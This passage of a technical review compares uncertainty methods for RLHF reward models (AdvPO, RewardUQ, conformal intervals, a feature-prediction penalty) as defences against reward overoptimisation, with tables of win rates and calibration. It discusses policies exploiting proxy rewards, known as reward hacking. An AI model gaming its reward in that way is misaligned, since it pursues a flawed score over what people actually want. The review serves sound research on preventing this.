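For the main test of benefit, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the original human preferences, restored a small KL penalty, and compared pairs of policies on 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. If the two judgments disagreed or GPT-4 called a tie, three people voted.

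AdvPO adds an uncertainty penalty and reference responses to PPO. The table shows the comparisons that help to separate their effects. Each entry gives the first policy's wins, ties and losses in percent, then wins minus losses with an approximate 95% margin, calculated here from the number of prompts.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20, net 11 ± 10 | 75 / 7 / 18, net 57 ± 15 |
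| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25, net 10.5 ± 11 | 55 / 6 / 39, net 16 ± 19 |
| PPO with a penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27, net 6.5 ± 11 | 50 / 20 / 30, net 20 ± 17 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5, net 6 ± 11 | 74 / 9 / 17, net 57 ± 15 |

The second row best isolates the effect of uncertainty, since both policies use references. Neither dataset alone rules out a difference of zero, but both results favour using uncertainty, and together they would be unlikely if it had no effect. The third row, where neither policy uses references, also favours using it. The margins cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs.

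On TL;DR, the references seem to matter more than the uncertainty. Giving them to PPO cuts AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and removing them from AdvPO hurts its performance as much as replacing it with PPO. Subtracting the reference's reward shifts PPO's objective by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. PPO's gain must therefore come from how training proceeds, perhaps because rewards measured against a reference for the same prompt are less noisy.

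Zhang and colleagues also chose the final checkpoint differently for PPO and AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which may favour an overoptimised policy. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty not keep rising. Applying this requirement to PPO would show how much of AdvPO's benefit comes from checkpoint selection.

The policy trained with AdvPO beat one trained with the three-model ensemble by 12.5 points on HH and 57 on TL;DR, and one trained with five LoRA adapters by 46.5 and 68. The simpler penalty on each response also beat the three-model ensemble, by 8.5 and 38 points. But that ensemble used 3-billion-parameter models, while the elliptical methods used a 7-billion-parameter one, so the ensemble may have lost because its rewards were worse, even if its uncertainty estimates were just as good. The comparison was fair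 in terms of memory, which a developer might care about.

AdvPO also beat the separate penalty on each response, by 11.5 and 37 points. But only AdvPO used references, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its less conservative penalty. On TL;DR, AdvPO without references lost to full AdvPO by 57 points, more than the separate penalty did, which suggests that the less conservative penalty didn't help there.

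### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training on purpose, to judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. It covers four ways of producing an interval:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Language model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that read the same embedding | Frozen |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head | Fine-tuned through the adapters |
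| Dropout | 20 random masks on the final embedding | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | Elliptical uncertainty of a linear head | Frozen |

The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reward of a response is taken to be the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

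The underlying language models came from two families. One was Qwen3, a general-purpose family, tested at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other was the Skywork reward models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 preference pairs, and evaluated it on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The paper repeated the training on two more datasets, with 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

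They call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let $W$ be the fraction of comparisons that the model ranks correctly, $C_T$ the fraction that it ranks correctly and confidently, and $C_F$ the fraction that it ranks wrongly and confidently. The main score is

$$\frac{C_T}{W+0.2\,(1-W)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-W)+0.2\,W}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy that is confident and right on 50% of comparisons, and confident and wrong on 5%, scores 0.46. With zero-width intervals, the same model would be confident on every comparison and score 0.40, and a model with 90% accuracy would score 0.62. The score therefore rewards good uncertainty estimates, but a moderate gain in accuracy can raise it more.

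The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did well on the Skywork models but fell behind the two fine-tuning methods on the generic Qwen3 models. Most earlier studies had started from generic models, so better starting models might have improved their results.

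This pattern fits the linear theory. A Bayesian linear head needs features that don't depend on the noise in its labels and a reward that is nearly linear in those features. Freezing the language model meets the first condition, provided the 26 million comparisons it was trained on earlier don't include the ones used to fit the head. That earlier training on preferences makes the second condition more plausible. But the Skywork models' better score also reflects higher accuracy, so it doesn't show how much their uncertainty estimates improved.

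The comparison between methods also depends on the interval multiplier $\beta$, which was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant would change which intervals overlap, and therefore the score, even though the ranking of responses by uncertainty would stay the same.

### Calibrated bounds that are too wide

To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups comparisons by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency. This expected calibration error was below 0.1 in most settings. A second measure counts a gap only when the observed frequency in a group lies outside the average bound. It was below 0.01 for the two models examined in detail and typically below 0.04 across all settings, although the error jumped for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

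Wide intervals can easily achieve low values on the second measure. An interval from 0 to 1 for every probability would have no error. Averaging within groups can also hide failures. For example, if half the comparisons in a group have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.5, and all have an upper bound of 0.75, the average frequency is 0.7. The group passes, although the bound is wrong for half its members.

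*RewardUQ*'s intervals for comparisons are probably wider than necessary, because it computes an interval for each response and then takes the largest and smallest possible difference. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons between embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the comparisons give no information about the first coordinate, so each response has an uncertainty of about 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the fitted rewards must differ by more than 1 before the intervals separate. But the first coordinate cancels in the difference, which has an uncertainty of only 0.1, so a gap of 0.05 would be enough. Applying the elliptical formula to $z^+-z^-$ would correct this and show whether the bounds are still calibrated when they are narrow.

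RewardBench differs from the training data, so these tests involve some distribution shift. But its responses were not chosen to maximise the score from the reward model being tested, as a policy's would be.

### Coverage from held-out errors

Conformal prediction gets its coverage guarantee from a counting argument. If a developer has 99 held-out responses with ratings, they can score each one by how large the reward model's error was. The score of a new response from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. An interval that includes every rating with a score up to the 90th smallest held-out score therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the new rating.

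The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out responses and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. It assumes nothing about the network's width, the kernel, the features or the noise distribution. The coverage is only an average over responses, so the intervals could contain every rating for easy prompts and hardly any for difficult ones.

Pan and colleagues use a version whose intervals vary between responses. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating, which divide the possible ratings into bins that should be equally likely. With 20 bins, for example, an interval of 18 neighbouring bins should contain 90% of ratings. If it takes 19 bins to cover 90% of the held-out ratings, the method uses the narrowest interval of 19 neighbouring bins for each new response.

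They prove that coverage holds on average under exchangeability. They also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual response as the data grow, but this requires independent data, ratings with a single-peaked distribution, and quantile estimates that converge to the true ones. The last condition assumes that the network eventually learns the right answer, which is what an interval on a particular response is supposed to check.

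A conformal interval covers the next rating, including its noise, whereas a confidence interval like those in the earlier sections covers the true reward. If annotators disagree widely about a kind of response, its conformal interval stays wide however much data the developer collects. The predicted quantiles also need not spread out on a response unlike any in the training data. The interval's width therefore may not distinguish disagreement among annotators from ignorance of the reward.

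### Results for the conformal method

Pan and colleagues trained on ratings instead of comparisons, using helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They held out 20% of the training data for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. To test how well the uncertainty estimates ranked errors, they measured each method's mean squared error on the half of the test set where it was most confident. For the baseline without uncertainty estimates, they used random halves.

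| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Conformal method of Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The new method has the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead is small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A method can do well on this measure either by recognising its mistakes or by making fewer of them, and errors on the full test set would help to separate the two. Pan and colleagues do not report measured coverage, the property that conformal prediction guarantees, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Their claim that the method reduces reward hacking therefore has no direct experimental support yet.

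They do describe how a policy would use the intervals. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training encourages responses with positive advantages and discourages the rest. In an example with four responses, a bad answer gets a reward of 20 and a good one gets 8. The average reward is 9, and the two answers' advantages are 1.66 and −0.15.

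Pan and colleagues would shrink each advantage according to the width of its interval. If the intervals imply a noise variance of 60 for the overrated answer and 4 for the others, their formula lowers the overrated answer's advantage from 1.66 to 0.65. But the good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.17, because the overrated answer's reward still counts fully in the average. Stopping training from discouraging the good answer would require a weighted average.

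### How selection breaks the guarantee

A policy optimized for high rewards violates exchangeability. Suppose that intervals cover 90% of the starting policy's responses, that all the misses are overestimates, and that these overrated responses score higher than all others. Best-of-16 sampling then picks an overrated response whenever its samples include one. If the samples are independent, this happens with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%, so coverage falls from 90% to 19%.

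Calibrating the intervals more strictly can preserve coverage under best-of-$n$ sampling. The interval for the selected response can miss only if the interval for at least one of the $n$ samples does, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the probability for a single sample. A developer who wants 90% coverage after best-of-16 can therefore calibrate the intervals to miss only 0.1/16, or about 0.6%, of ordinary samples. This requires at least 159 rated responses from the starting policy, each to a different prompt, while best-of-512 requires at least 5,119. The intervals may be very wide, but the guarantee holds however the reward model chooses among the samples.

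Reinforcement learning has no such limit on $n$. A trained policy can write responses that its starting policy would almost never have produced, so held-out samples from the starting policy may include no similar responses. Adaptive recalibration would need new ratings as the policy changes, and Pan and colleagues list it as future work.

### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu and colleagues measure how unusual a response looks to the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the features at one of the reward model's layers, using responses that the policy wrote for the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. If the features of a new response are $T(x,y)$ and the prediction is $P(x,y)$, the adjusted reward is

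$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2 .$$

Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The policy generated up to 512 responses per problem, and one was selected using the reward model, the penalty or both. The predictor, still trained only on GSM8K, was also tested on harder mathematics problems and on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any sample size, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

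| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevents most of the damage from heavy selection on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model entirely works best. The penalty selects typical responses, which on these datasets are more often correct than the ones the reward model scores highest, so it can't be acting as an error bar on a useful score.

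Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although the answer ignored the required format. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. The penalty favors typical responses, which could do harm on tasks where good answers are unusual, such as creative writing.

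### Why the theory doesn't explain this penalty

Random network distillation, which inspired this method, uses a random network as its target. Kernel theory supports it because, at infinite width, its expected error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. Yu and colleagues also tested this version, with the penalty weight at 0.8. On GSM8K at 512 samples, accuracy was 71.2% with the reward model alone, 74.9% with a random target, and 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target. The random target, which is the version the theory covers, therefore improved accuracy less than half as much as the reward model's features did.

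The better version lacks that justification because its target is one particular function instead of a random draw. Its prediction error can be large either because similar data were missing or because the features are hard for a small network to predict. Larger predictors roughly halved the reconstruction error, from about 0.25 to 0.13, but made the penalty less effective, with final accuracy of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also learned to reconstruct the features of unusual responses.

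They prove that the penalty helps in a simplified model. In this model, each response is a Gaussian vector, the true reward is linear and depends on only a few directions, and the learned reward is correct in those directions but adds an irrelevant linear term in the others. If the irrelevant term is independent of the true reward and has the same variance, ordinary best-of-$n$ achieves 71% of the best possible expected reward at every $n$. With the penalty, the fraction approaches 100% as $n$ grows.

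In this independent Gaussian case, ordinary best-of-$n$ is suboptimal but never gets worse with more samples, for the same reason that simple Gaussian noise couldn't explain the results of Gao and colleagues. The model therefore explains why ignoring irrelevant features helps, but not why accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% in the experiment.

### Measuring coverage after optimisation

The missing coverage test is possible with a gold model, because the true reward of every response is known. Zhang and colleagues already recorded the three quantities required for the test. For each response, a developer would calculate the difference between its gold reward and that of a reference response to the same prompt, then check whether this difference lies within the interval for the fitted difference. Using differences removes the arbitrary constant in the rewards. The labels should contain no random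 flips unless the reward model accounts for them.

Repeating the check every few hundred steps would show whether coverage declines as the policy trains. If the true coverage is 95%, 1,000 independent responses at each stage are enough to estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points. The result would probably be optimistic, because a gold model and a proxy from the same family of language models probably share some mistakes that people wouldn't make.

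With human annotators, the true reward can't be observed, so a single choice between two responses can't show whether an interval contained it. But a developer can apply *RewardUQ*'s calibration measure to new comparisons between the trained policy's responses and the references. With 500 comparisons sorted into five groups by predicted bound, each group's observed frequency has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. This would detect a reward model that makes confident but wrong predictions about the trained policy's responses, though it wouldn't verify individual intervals.
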